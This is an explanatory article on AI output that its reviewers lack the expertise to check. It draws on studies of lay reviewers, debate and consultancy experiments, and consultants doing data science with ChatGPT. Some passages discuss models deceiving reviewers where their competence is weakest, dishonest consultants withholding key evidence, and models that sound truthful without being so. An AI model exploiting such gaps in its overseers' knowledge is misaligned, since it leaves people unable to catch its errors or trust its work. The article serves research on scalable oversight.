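# AI output that exceeds the competence of the person reviewing it

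## What it means for AI output to exceed its reviewer's competence

An AI output exceeds its reviewer's competence when it could contain an error that the reviewer would miss but a suitable expert would notice. The reviewer is whoever must approve, correct or reject the output, such as a manager, a doctor, or a paid rater whose judgements are used to train a model. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call this person the overseer. The output does not have to be advanced. Even a routine tax calculation exceeds the reviewer's competence if the reviewer does not know the tax rules.

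Suppose an office manager at a small firm asks an AI agent (a model that works through a multi-step task on its own) for a customer database. The agent delivers database code, a privacy notice and a calculation of the sales tax on each order. The manager, who can judge only the layout, moves the phone number above the postal address on the entry form and approves everything. But the code lets anyone with the web address read the customer table, the notice leaves out a right the law gives to customers, and the calculation uses an outdated tax rate. A web developer, a privacy lawyer and a bookkeeper would each find one of these errors quickly, but all of the work looks finished to the manager.

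Many real applications contain errors like the one in the code. *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* reports that Dor Zvi and a team at the security firm RedAccess analysed thousands of web applications that people had built with AI software tools. More than 5,000 had virtually no security or authentication. Around 40 percent of the apps exposed sensitive data, including medical information and logs of customer conversations. These figures don't show how many of the makers would have recognised the lack of security had they looked for it, since some may simply have been careless.

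### Parts, competence and silence

A *part* is a piece of an output that can be right or wrong by itself, such as a clause, a calculation or a function in a program. This division is a little artificial, because some errors are mismatches between pieces. For example, a privacy notice may promise to delete records after a year while the code never deletes anything, yet each looks fine when read alone. In such a case it makes sense to treat the promise and the code meant to implement it as one part.

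*Competence* means a reviewer's chance of detecting an error in a given kind of part, with the time and tools normally available. It is always specific to the kind of part. The office manager, for example, has high competence for form layouts but very low competence for access rules. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the literature on the skills researchers need when they work with AI, supports tying competence to subject matter. The reviewed studies reported domain expertise more often than any other competency, on the ground that only someone who knows the subject can see subtle errors and superficial reasoning.

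Measuring a reviewer's competence requires two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct parts the reviewer rejects. The *detection gap* is an expert's detection rate minus the actual reviewer's on the same parts.

A *mismatch* exists when an output contains a part whose errors its reviewer would seldom detect, though a suitable expert would detect them. "Seldom" has no sharp threshold. If the expert would miss the errors too, the part is simply hard, and sending it to the expert gains little. A mismatch depends on the reviewer as well as the part, so giving the tax calculation to a bookkeeper instead of the manager removes the mismatch without changing the calculation. A mismatch can also exist when the output has no errors, since the manager could not vouch for the tax rate even if it were correct.

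The mismatch is *silent* when neither the output nor the review process marks the part as beyond the reviewer's competence. If the agent had added a line advising the manager to have a bookkeeper confirm the rate, or if the firm had a rule that all tax figures go to its accountant, the manager would have known to have the rate checked, even without knowing any more about tax. A general awareness of one's limits is a poor substitute for such a warning. A manager who admits to knowing nothing about databases may still have no idea that one setting, in a file that never appears on screen, controls who can read the customer table.

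### What an approval is worth

Output that a reviewer has approved should be less likely to contain an error, but how much less likely varies widely with the share of errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 parts are wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct part. A reviewer who detects 80% of errors rejects 80 parts and approves 920, of which 20 are wrong, so the chance of error in an approved part falls from 10% to 2.2%. A reviewer who detects only 10% of errors rejects 10 parts and approves 990, of which 90 are wrong, so the chance falls only to 9.1%. The signature looks the same in both cases, so a director who sees it on the file can't tell how much the review reduced the chance of error.

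In general, if *p* is the chance of error before review, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that an approved part is wrong is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The false alarm rate matters too. If a reviewer rejects 10% of bad parts and 10% of good ones, *d* equals *f* and the formula gives exactly *p*. The reviewer looks diligent because they send work back and ask for changes, but their review adds no information.

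Small differences in each part's chance of error add up over a whole delivery. If we treat the office manager's order as four parts (the layout, the rest of the code, the notice and the tax calculation), each with an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 34% before review. If the manager detects 80% of layout errors and 10% of the others, and approves everything, the chance is still about 26%. If a reviewer with an 80% detection rate had approved each part, it would be about 8%.

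A second approval from a similar colleague doesn't help much either. It would take about fifteen reviewers who each catch 10% of errors to match one who catches 80%, and that assumes the fifteen miss errors independently. They probably wouldn't, because people who lack the same knowledge tend to overlook the same things.

### How often people take on such work

In *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use lay outside the user's own occupation. They took a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupation groups and used a model to match each message to a work activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, their study of professionals doing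 a data-science task with an AI agent.

Of the messages, 61.5% were generic, such as requests for help with emails or scheduling, 21.8% fell within the user's occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks historically associated with a different one. Excluding the generic messages, 43.5% concerned tasks from another occupation, and among people in customer experience 77% did. The office manager's order is quite typical. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance, and troubleshooting computer applications was among the three most common engineering tasks in every group outside engineering.

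Workplace size made a modest difference. Among users who sent a moderate number of messages, the share was 18.9% in workspaces of two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred, while the heaviest users showed no steady trend. Chin and Richmond suggest that workers in small organisations may turn to AI because there is no specialist to delegate to. If so, there is often no specialist to check the result either. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The people who used the tools at these businesses were often also responsible for what went to clients, and they usually found it harder to make a draft defensible enough to send than to produce one.

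The 16.8% figure could overstate or understate how common mismatches are. Chin and Richmond count a designer who has written code for ten years as working outside the occupation, and a tax lawyer with a question about shipping law as working inside it. They could not observe whether anyone used the output or whether a specialist reviewed it. They also recorded only the main activity in each message, so they would classify the office manager's request under one activity, perhaps engineering, and omit the privacy notice and the tax calculation.

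### Too little time, work beyond everyone, and deception

A bookkeeper with forty files to sign before lunch will miss errors too, but more time would fix that. Another hour would help the office manager little, because the tax rate would still be unfamiliar. The distinction is not sharp, since the manager could learn the sales-tax rules with a few weeks of study, so the definition of competence refers to the time normally available. In practice, the distinction matters when choosing whether to pay for more hours from the same reviewer or an hour from a different one.

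Some AI output can't be checked by a person reading it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Claude, the company's model, and came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. There was no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

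Nobody reads all of that or needs to, because every proof must pass Lean's kernel, a small trusted program. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that Lean's developers also recommend running several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Rubinstein (2026) did this in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof, and a second, independent kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. The person running these programs does not need to know any number theory to check the steps of the proof.

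A reviewer's competence still matters when software checks a proof. The checker can confirm that millions of lines of proof establish a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the few lines of the statement mean what people think they mean. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement in the code is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would see this, but another reader could easily approve the code.

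Lean would reject any proof of that false sentence, but it would accept a valid proof of a true sentence that differs from the one people had in mind. OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and by the count on Xena, the code in around 38 cases does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not have this problem. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain that experts had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

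The office manager has the opposite problem. No kernel exists to check privacy notices, but many people could read this one and notice that it leaves out a right.

Finally, a mismatch between the output and the reviewer's competence differs from deliberate deception because it requires no bad intent. The agent may have used the old tax rate because that rate was common in its training text, and the office manager would miss this honest error as easily as a deliberate one. The two problems can overlap, because a model trying to deceive the manager would be more likely to succeed in the tax calculation than in the layout.

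### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Alignment researchers came to the problem by thinking about systems far more capable than the people in charge of them. Paul Christiano posed an early version called informed oversight, which Taylor et al. (2016) included among eight research topics for advanced machine learning. The problem is how to train a system so that its actions help an overseer assess its performance accurately. The office manager's agent would fall short of this even if all its work were correct, because nothing it delivered helps the manager assess that work.

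The broader research field is now called scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This is hard to study directly because, if a model outperforms everyone at a task, it is unclear who could judge whether the supervision worked.

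In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this that she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than one group of people and less than another. The less knowledgeable group supervises the model, with whatever help the researchers can devise, and tries to reach the judgements the experts would have reached. For instance, people who cannot program might try to get a coding model to perform as well as it would if software engineers guided it. The experts do not supervise the model, but researchers score the supervision against their answers to measure how much of the detection gap a given method closes.

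Anthropic tried a simple version with two sets of questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY asks about long texts, here with a time limit so that lack of time stood in for lack of knowledge. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. This is encouraging for people who know they face a hard question and set out to answer it. The office manager had no question to answer, only a finished delivery with one familiar part and several unfamiliar ones.

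## Lay reviewers checking AI answers in law, surgery and Lojban

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge a finished AI answer. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom an AI's answers to questions from fields that few of them knew. The freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each answer on the web, and they were right about as often as if they had accepted every answer.

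### Forty-eight answers from GPT-4

Each freelancer worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language like Esperanto. The AI was a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers chose the questions so that it answered nine of the twelve in each field (75%) correctly. They took the law and surgery questions from study books and reworded them so that nobody could find the originals by pasting the questions into Google. Domain experts confirmed that each question still had one clearly correct answer.

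The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives one of the Lojban questions in full. The task is to choose which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The only difference is that one sentence uses *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, on the grounds that *krixa* means to scream. A reviewer who has never seen Lojban can look up both words in an online dictionary, but will find it much harder to tell whether grammar also matters.

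For each question, the reviewers used a slider to rate how likely each answer was. They set it before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after doing research without other AI tools. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A random half also received six research questions, each marked with a priority, that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. For the funeral sentence, the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa* had high priority and idiomatic nuances had low priority.

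Participants earned $17.50 per question. The last 39 could also earn a $15 bonus for a right answer, so they had a good reason to look for GPT-4's mistakes.

### No better than accepting everything

Reviewers who had the research questions finished with 73% of their answers right, and those without them finished with 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without doing any research would have scored 75%. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of four more right answers out of 48, so the questions probably did not help that much, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

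Reviewers who score 74% may still have rejected some answers. On a two-choice question, rejecting a wrong answer gains a point and rejecting a right one loses a point. A reviewer who rejects three of GPT-4's twelve wrong answers and four of its 36 right ones scores 35 out of 48, or 73%. This reviewer has detected 25% of the errors, but the false alarms have cancelled the gain in score. Nine of the 41 answers they approved are wrong, so the error rate has fallen only from 25% to 22%.

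In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could not search the web. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly, it got exactly one of each person's four wrong. People still settled on the right answer to that question in 72 of the 192 cases, a detection rate of 38%. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that people also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. About 20% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

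Even the 38% overstates how well the reviewers did. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. A few more were due to luck or a mistake with the slider. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, people had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. They would have had less to work with if the model had been wrong but consistent.

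Another ten people answered the main study's 48 questions using web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two got about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 reviewers, while another two got 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing GPT-4's answers helped weaker reviewers and held back stronger ones. But the group was very small, and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people at random. They also trained a later model on recordings of how the two top scorers had searched, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

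The ten-person result suggests that the 106 reviewers might have missed a useful signal, which is whether their own research agreed with GPT-4's answer. If a person's own research is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. The other 38% would be the ones to send to an expert. Real errors are not fully independent, because some questions are hard for everyone, and a reviewer who sees the AI's answer before doing any research loses much of the independence that remains.

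### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

After their research, reviewers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong and even when they had a bonus at stake. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat in telling the two apart.

The reviewers' written comments help explain this. One, who had accepted a wrong answer about a medical condition, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another found a legal question hard to understand and "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues found that reviewers whose research turned up nothing to contradict GPT-4 often took this as support for its answer.

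Finding nothing that contradicts an answer is evidence that the answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never makes a right answer look wrong. If the research would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right to 94%. If it would expose only 10%, the chance rises to 77%. A freelancer who researches a surgical question and finds no problem has learned very little compared with a surgeon who does the same. The freelancer may feel just as reassured, though, because someone new to a field can't easily tell how much their search would have missed.

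The research questions might have fixed this by pointing people to the weak parts of the answers. For each of the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the researchers asked a domain expert which of the six suggested research questions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Every set contained at least one helpful suggestion, but on average the experts judged 39% of all suggestions useful, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. They approved 10 of 18 suggestions in surgery and 4 of 18 in Lojban. A reviewer who followed an unhelpful suggestion would usually confirm a claim that was true but irrelevant. One participant described researching each suggestion and finding that the results matched the AI's answer.

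Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The comments fit this explanation, but the experiment can't fully separate bias from lack of knowledge. An unbiased reviewer who didn't understand hearsay rules could also read for 20 minutes and find nothing wrong. The difference affects the remedy, because a reminder to look for contrary evidence could reduce bias but wouldn't supply the missing legal knowledge.

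*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check would let a false claim pass from how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. More care can keep a reviewer from misreading the right rule, but it doesn't help a reviewer who looks up an irrelevant word, because that check lets the error pass even when done perfectly.

### Experts against skilled people with web access

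An older test shows how much expertise can add to a web search. In 2024, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions when the test came out, and later models have done much better.

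The gap of 31 points or more is probably close to the largest that would remain when non-experts can search the web, because GPQA's questions were written to defeat searching. The non-experts also answered the questions themselves, with no AI answer to accept or reject. Still, they were capable and had plenty of time, and much of what they lacked was the background to recognise a relevant page and apply it.

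### Why an earlier experiment looked more encouraging

Participants in Anthropic's 2022 experiment scored much higher when they could chat with an AI assistant. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, they got 57.2% of four-choice questions right alone and 75.4% with the assistant. The assistant by itself also got 57.2% when it answered directly, and 65.6% with the best prompting method. On QuALITY, where participants had five minutes for a story of around 5,000 words, they got 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, whose own best score was 66.9%.

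The experiment was small, with five people working on each set, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person outperformed the assistant unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real reviewers do not. The bigger issue is how the gains came about. Recchia and colleagues obtained the conversations and found that longer chats went with worse results on MMLU, where participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. A second group of conversations, with a stronger model, showed the same pattern.

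This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. If unaided participants knew some answers for certain and guessed the others, a score of 57.2% means they knew about 43%. If they kept those answers and accepted the assistant's answer on the other 57% of questions, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score roughly 76% without checking anything. That is almost exactly what participants scored with the assistant.

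The calculation is generous because it assumes that people know exactly which answers they know, and that the assistant does as well on the questions people find hard as on the rest. The message counts also don't prove that people followed the rule, since a hard question may lead to both a long chat and a wrong answer. Even so, the gain on MMLU could have come from people pooling their knowledge with the assistant's, without anyone detecting an error in its work. Pooling doesn't protect people on questions where they know nothing, and it helps less as models come to know most of what people know. Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment had little knowledge to pool, as they scored only 55% before talking to the model.

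The rule would have helped little on QuALITY, because hardly anyone already knows the plot of an obscure story, and chat length made no difference to accuracy there. According to their notes, participants did something closer to real checking: they asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then found the passage in the story and read it themselves. This worked because they were short of time, not competence. Anyone who reads English well can judge a passage from a story once they have found it, but a lay reviewer who finds the right passage in a surgery textbook may still be unable to judge it.

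### Debate, and a fairer test of it

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either picks one, might help a lone reviewer. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single consultant arguing for one answer. A person deciding whether to accept an AI's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

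Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. An opponent helps because they can bring up evidence that a dishonest speaker leaves out. In 52% of their mistakes with human consultants, judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest one. When GPT-4 filled both roles, debate's advantage disappeared, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and judges saw through it 87% of the time.

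*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate, using stronger AI debaters that could show the judge verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and 60% unaided. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when consultants were. If this holds for people as well, a reviewer who hears from only one AI will do worse as models become better at arguing.

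A serious objection to these comparisons is that the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Always trusting such a consultant gives a score of 50%, whereas trusting GPT-4 in the freelancers' experiment gave 75%. A method that beats consultancy may therefore still do worse than trusting a model that is usually right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged statements about COVID-19, also used an even split of true and false claims.

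The even split gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones, so they can measure detection rates precisely. Michael and colleagues also meant it to represent a worst case, a model that has learned to sound truthful without being truthful. But an office manager can't use results from an even split to judge whether debate would improve on trusting an agent that is right most of the time.

*Open consultancy* comes closer to the manager's situation, because the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. Fabien Roger proposed it in 2024, in a stricter form that also trains the consultant to be convincing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested the simpler version with large language models (LLMs) as judges in place of people. The judges were just as convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it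 chose the right one. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges did a bit worse if that answer was right and much better if it was wrong. Whether adding an opponent is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

Some evidence suggests a similar effect in people. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model's answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model, but they did not improve significantly more than the others after talking to the model.

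*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment, which recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as debater and consultant. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, a difficulty that earlier debate experiments had mostly avoided. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not really change after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

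So debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, which is encouraging given the freelancers' results. However, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing on a two-choice question. Judges' confidence was informative but far from reliable. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time. Carro and colleagues also assigned the consultant its side, so their experiment does not test debate against open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

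### How far the results carry

Two-choice questions make review easier than it usually is. The freelancers knew which claim was in doubt and what the correct answer would be if GPT-4 was wrong. The office manager has no second tax rate to compare with the one on the invoice, and no reason to check the tax calculation rather than the privacy notice. But some real work allows checks that a legal question does not. For example, the manager could try to open the customer table from a computer that is not logged in.

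Current models are far better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 and make fewer errors on questions like these, but this doesn't make reviewers more useful. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the reviewer performs as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, detecting 38% of errors and wrongly flagging 18% of correct answers. The reviewer would finish with 80% of answers right, 15 points worse than accepting everything. In practice, people would probably learn to reject fewer answers, but then they would also miss more of the remaining errors.

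Of the 116 people in the main study and the small web-only group, 16 reported professional experience or higher study in medicine and 10 in law, but among the reviewers this made no clear difference to the results. Lay reviewers scored low, but the researchers did not test experts on the same answers with the same 20-minute limit, so the experiment does not measure the detection gap between the two groups. Measuring that gap requires material in which experts have already marked the errors, such as the FindTheFlaws datasets.

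Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, and they write that their results support few conclusions about scalable oversight in general. A debate with several turns, or better research questions, might have helped more. They also expect confirmation bias may be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate, for instance because the reviewers are experts.

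## Professionals using AI for data science beyond their training

The freelancers judged answers to questions that researchers had set. At work, people more often use AI to produce unfamiliar material themselves, then decide whether it is good enough to hand in. Chin and Richmond found that they often do this, but the figures don't measure whether the work is as good as a specialist's, as Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) points out.

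In a 2024 experiment, management consultants using GPT-4 nearly matched professional data scientists on two of three tasks. In a 2026 experiment, professionals from several occupations used a coding agent to predict which employees would leave a company. Of the fifteen who trained a model, eleven built a circular one without noticing, so its score did not show whether it could predict who would leave.

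### Consultants with GPT-4 against data scientists

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. Half of the consultants could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 and had a short training session on prompting it. The others had a session on using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant had up to 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three, and 487 completed both. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

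The coding task was to write Python code that cleaned and merged two sets of sales data and found the five customers with the highest average cost. In the prediction task, consultants used the results of international football matches to estimate how predictable each match was. The statistics task included checking advice from ChatGPT. The researchers designed all three tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong if a consultant simply gave it the question.

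| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below | 14 points below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below | 17 or 18 |

*Average scores relative to the data scientists, in percentage points. Wiles and colleagues give the gain on prediction as 17 in some places and 18 in others.*

These gains are large, and the 14-point gap in coding could be due to chance. But a firm assigning the work today would compare the consultants with data scientists who also use AI, so the practical gap is probably wider.

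A consultant could also score well on coding without producing a usable answer, because the score is the weighted share of ten steps that the consultant got right. Wiles and colleagues had planned to score the final answer, but only five of the 167 consultants who submitted code with ChatGPT's help named all five customers correctly, and nobody without ChatGPT did. The time limit explains some of this, and some of the data scientists may also have failed to name all five.

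The consultants' remaining errors were mostly in handling missing and duplicate values. With ChatGPT, they stayed about 20 points behind the data scientists on that task, but came within about 6 points on loading and tidying the data and about 8 on merging and filtering. One likely reason is that code that fails to merge two tables tends to stop with an error message, while code that counts the same order twice runs normally and prints the wrong total.

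The prediction task had no single right answer, so the score measures how close a consultant's estimates came to the closest set from a data scientist. Consultants with ChatGPT finished about 14 minutes faster than the others, who took 68 minutes on average. Those with ChatGPT left more than half an hour unused, although this was the task where they were furthest behind. They may have thought they had finished, or they may not have been able to think of anything else to check.

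Their background also seems to have mattered more here. Without ChatGPT, competent coders did no better on the prediction task than people who had never coded. With it, the coders gained 27 points, while the people who had never coded gained 9, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, but it fits the idea that an AI that needs supervision is most useful to people who can supervise it.

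With ChatGPT, even people who had never coded reached 84% of the data scientists' score on the coding task. BCG's own report on the trial, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), gives a good explanation. Consultants often clean data with tools that need no code, so they "knew what to expect from a correct output" and could judge the table even though they couldn't write the Python.

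In the same report, Sack and colleagues warn that consultants with ChatGPT were "more likely to be led astray" on the prediction task than those without it, though they give no rate. They attribute this to people pasting in the whole task, after which ChatGPT tended to misunderstand the goal. ChatGPT users still scored better on average, so the tool must have helped some people a lot while misleading others. A manager who knows only the average gain can't tell how likely a particular analysis is to be bad.

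### Fact-checking ChatGPT's statistical advice

Part of the statistics task was a genuine review exercise. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*, print the questions. Consultants saw five rows of data about couples who had bought a home together, including their ages, incomes, the price and whether they took out a mortgage. Two of the ages were missing. Then came ChatGPT's plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage:

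1. Explore and clean the data, filling in missing values (with the average, for example) or removing those rows.
2. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the model on the training set.
4. Evaluate it on the test set with several measures of accuracy.

The consultants had to choose suitable cleaning steps from a list, explain why the evaluation needed so many measures, and say whether they would change the order of the steps and why.

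A careful data scientist would split the data before filling in missing values, even though the plan looks sensible. The test set stands in for couples the model has never seen. Suppose the 80% of couples in the training set have an average age of 40 and the 20% in the test set have an average age of 50. An analyst who fills in missing ages before splitting will use the overall average, 42, which puts a little information about the test couples into the training data. The effect here is tiny, but with other kinds of cleaning it can be large enough to make a poor model look good.

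ChatGPT raised the consultants' scores for finding errors by 39 points, nearly closing their 42-point gap with the data scientists. It raised their scores by 19 points on questions about graphs and 7 on probability. So people with little statistical training could use an AI to find faults in an AI's advice, which is more encouraging than any of the freelancers' results.

The exercise gave them a lot of help, however. A reviewer who is asked "Would you change the order of any of the above steps?" learns where the problem might be. The freelancers had research questions too, but GPT-4 had written those, and most were unhelpful. The questions in this task were written by BCG's data scientists and their partners at OpenAI, who knew which points mattered. A consultant who received the same plan mid-project would have had no particular reason to ask about the order. The marking is also a small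 worry, because GPT-4 Turbo graded the free-text answers. A data scientist validated the grading, but a model may still favour answers that resemble its own.

### Little learning and worse forecasts

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how likely three coin tosses are to give three heads. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better overall than those who had not. They were about 5 points ahead on one question and 7.5 behind on another. Sack and colleagues add that people who had done the coding task scored no higher than those who had not.

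Nobody had told the consultants there would be a test, and 90 minutes is a short time to learn statistics. Even so, if a colleague had sent them a similar analysis the following week, they would have been no better at checking it on their own than before they produced one.

Consultants who used ChatGPT in the trial also became worse at predicting what GPT-4 could do, because their confidence rose mostly on problems where it was already too high. The researchers described seven problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each. It almost never solved four of them, including choosing the best move in noughts and crosses and splitting a bill between people who had ordered different items. Consultants who had not used ChatGPT in the trial gave it about a 70% chance on those four, on average, compared with about 77% among those who had. The two groups were equally confident on two of the three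 problems that GPT-4 usually solved.

These problems had little to do with data science, so the result doesn't show that the consultants misjudged GPT-4 on the work they had just done. More likely, GPT-4 had helped them with something difficult, and they assumed it would do at least as well on problems that looked easier.

In a Fortune commentary, *GenAI as an 'exoskeleton'*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2024) accept that workers who use AI this way must still validate its output, and that this takes some expertise and possibly a specialist. They suggest giving specialists small reviewing roles and keeping to lower-risk work where specialists are hard to find. That seems right, but the trial can't show how much such a reviewer would add, because it measured the quality of the consultants' work, not whether they knew which of their answers were wrong.

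### How a useless model can look almost perfect

The 2026 experiment did look at whether people understood what they handed in. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professionals to prototype a model of which employees leave. The dataset covered things like meetings and email but did not record who had left. The researchers stated this in the written brief and told participants to construct a stand-in for the missing information.

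This can lead to an error called *label leakage*. The label is what a model is supposed to predict, and it leaks when the model's inputs already reveal it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and no record of who left. An analyst labels the 150 people with fewer than five hours of meetings a week as having left, on the theory that people withdraw before they quit. The analyst trains a model on 800 employees, with meeting hours among the inputs, and tests it on the other 200. The model learns the five-hour rule and matches the analyst's labels for nearly all 200.

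Now suppose 100 people really left, for reasons unrelated to meeting hours. About 15 of the 150 people with few meetings would have left, the same 10% as in the whole company. The model would miss 85 actual leavers and wrongly flag 135 people who stayed, so it would be right 78% of the time. Predicting that nobody leaves would be right 90% of the time. The near-perfect test score shows only that the model has recovered the analyst's definition. Testing on employees left out of the training data doesn't help, because their labels come from the same definition.

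This circularity can be harder to spot in real notebooks. An agent might combine six columns into a risk score, label the highest scorers as leavers, and then remove the score from the model's inputs but keep the six columns. An analyst can avoid the circularity by removing those columns too, or by using earlier weeks to predict a later one. Even then, the analyst would need real records of who left to know whether the model predicts departures.

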